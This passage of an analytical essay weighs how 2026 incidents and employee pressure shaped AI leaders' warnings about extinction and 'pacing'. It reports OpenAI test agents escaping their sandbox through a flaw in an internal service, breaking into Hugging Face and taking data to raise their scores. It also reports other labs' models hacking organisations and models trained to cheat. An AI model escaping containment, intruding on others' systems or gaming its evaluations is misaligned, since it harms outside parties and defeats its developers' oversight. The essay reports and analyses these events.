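OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reports that the agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet. They found a flaw in an internal service for downloading approved software and used it to move through OpenAI's systems until they reached the internet. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of material related to the test, broke in, and took information that improved their scores.

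Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

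The breach can't have started the leaders' warnings. Amodei wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" in his January essay, more than five months before the breach. Hassabis called for a standards body on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Other incidents could have influenced him, since a version of Mythos had escaped its sandbox in April, but none of these events explains the warnings of 2025.

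The breach explains much of what changed in September. Amodei based his botnet warning on it and gave a timeframe of 6 to 12 months, while his earlier estimate of 25 percent had none. He also dropped his objection to slowing down, partly because of what the agents had done. Loss of control became Altman's first concern, ahead of concentrated power, although he had already mentioned loss of control at the Federal Reserve event a year earlier.

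Still, it isn't clear that the breach should make anyone more worried about extinction. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that the summer's hacks involved a narrow kind of system. The developers had given the agents hacking tools, removed the usual guardrails and let the agents run unsupervised for days. He thinks companies could stop building such agents and lose almost no revenue, and he doesn't believe that agents based on language models can become superintelligent on their own. But he adds that such agents could still do a great deal of harm.

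Amodei gave Cooper an explanation that partly supports Newport. He said developers had mistakenly trained models in environments that encouraged them to cheat and to hack their way out (Mint's *'World has to work together...'*). Developers can find and correct a training mistake, so the breach is good evidence that they needed more time. It is much weaker evidence for Hubinger's 10 percent, because Hubinger was worried about future systems and thought present ones posed little risk.

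However, it does undermine one reason for confidence. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in the sandbox and failed, even though they were far from superintelligent. A company that can't contain today's agents has a harder time arguing that it will contain much more capable ones.

### Pressure from employees

In July, after the breach, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. According to Lichtenberg, senior staff signed too, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The companies' leaders then took up the letter's main request and its vocabulary. Two months later Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and he, Altman and the press have talked of "pacing" ever since.

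Coxon's post came even closer to Amodei's essay, just four days before it. That timing suggests a link, but Amodei and Altman were probably already moving in this direction. Axios reports that days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said AI was entering a frightening phase. When Altman agreed with Amodei on 12 September, he said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Coxon may have affected when they spoke and how strongly, but he can't have given them the idea.

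Coxon had a clearer effect on the questions they faced. His post passed 150 million views, about 25 times as many as the resignation post of Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint. Lichtenberg attributes this mainly to timing. Polls had shown a majority against data centres since about March 2026, so a warning about AI reached people who already disliked the industry. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

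Once millions of people had read the employees' posts, an interviewer was almost bound to ask Amodei whether AI might kill everyone. Leaders' answers depend heavily on the question, and Amodei came closer to endorsing an extinction claim on CNN than he had in any essay. The employees therefore got leaders discussing extinction in public again, though the leaders mostly avoided the word.

Employees pressed their companies again in November. Just before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei confirmed part of this in his essay a few days later and announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).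 That makes pressure from staff a likelier influence, though he may have decided on the delay before Axios published its report.

The employees' influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because the breach also helped prompt the letter. The best comparison is with February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril". His post got about a million views. There had not yet been a breach on the scale of July's to give a concrete example of the danger, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the same month.
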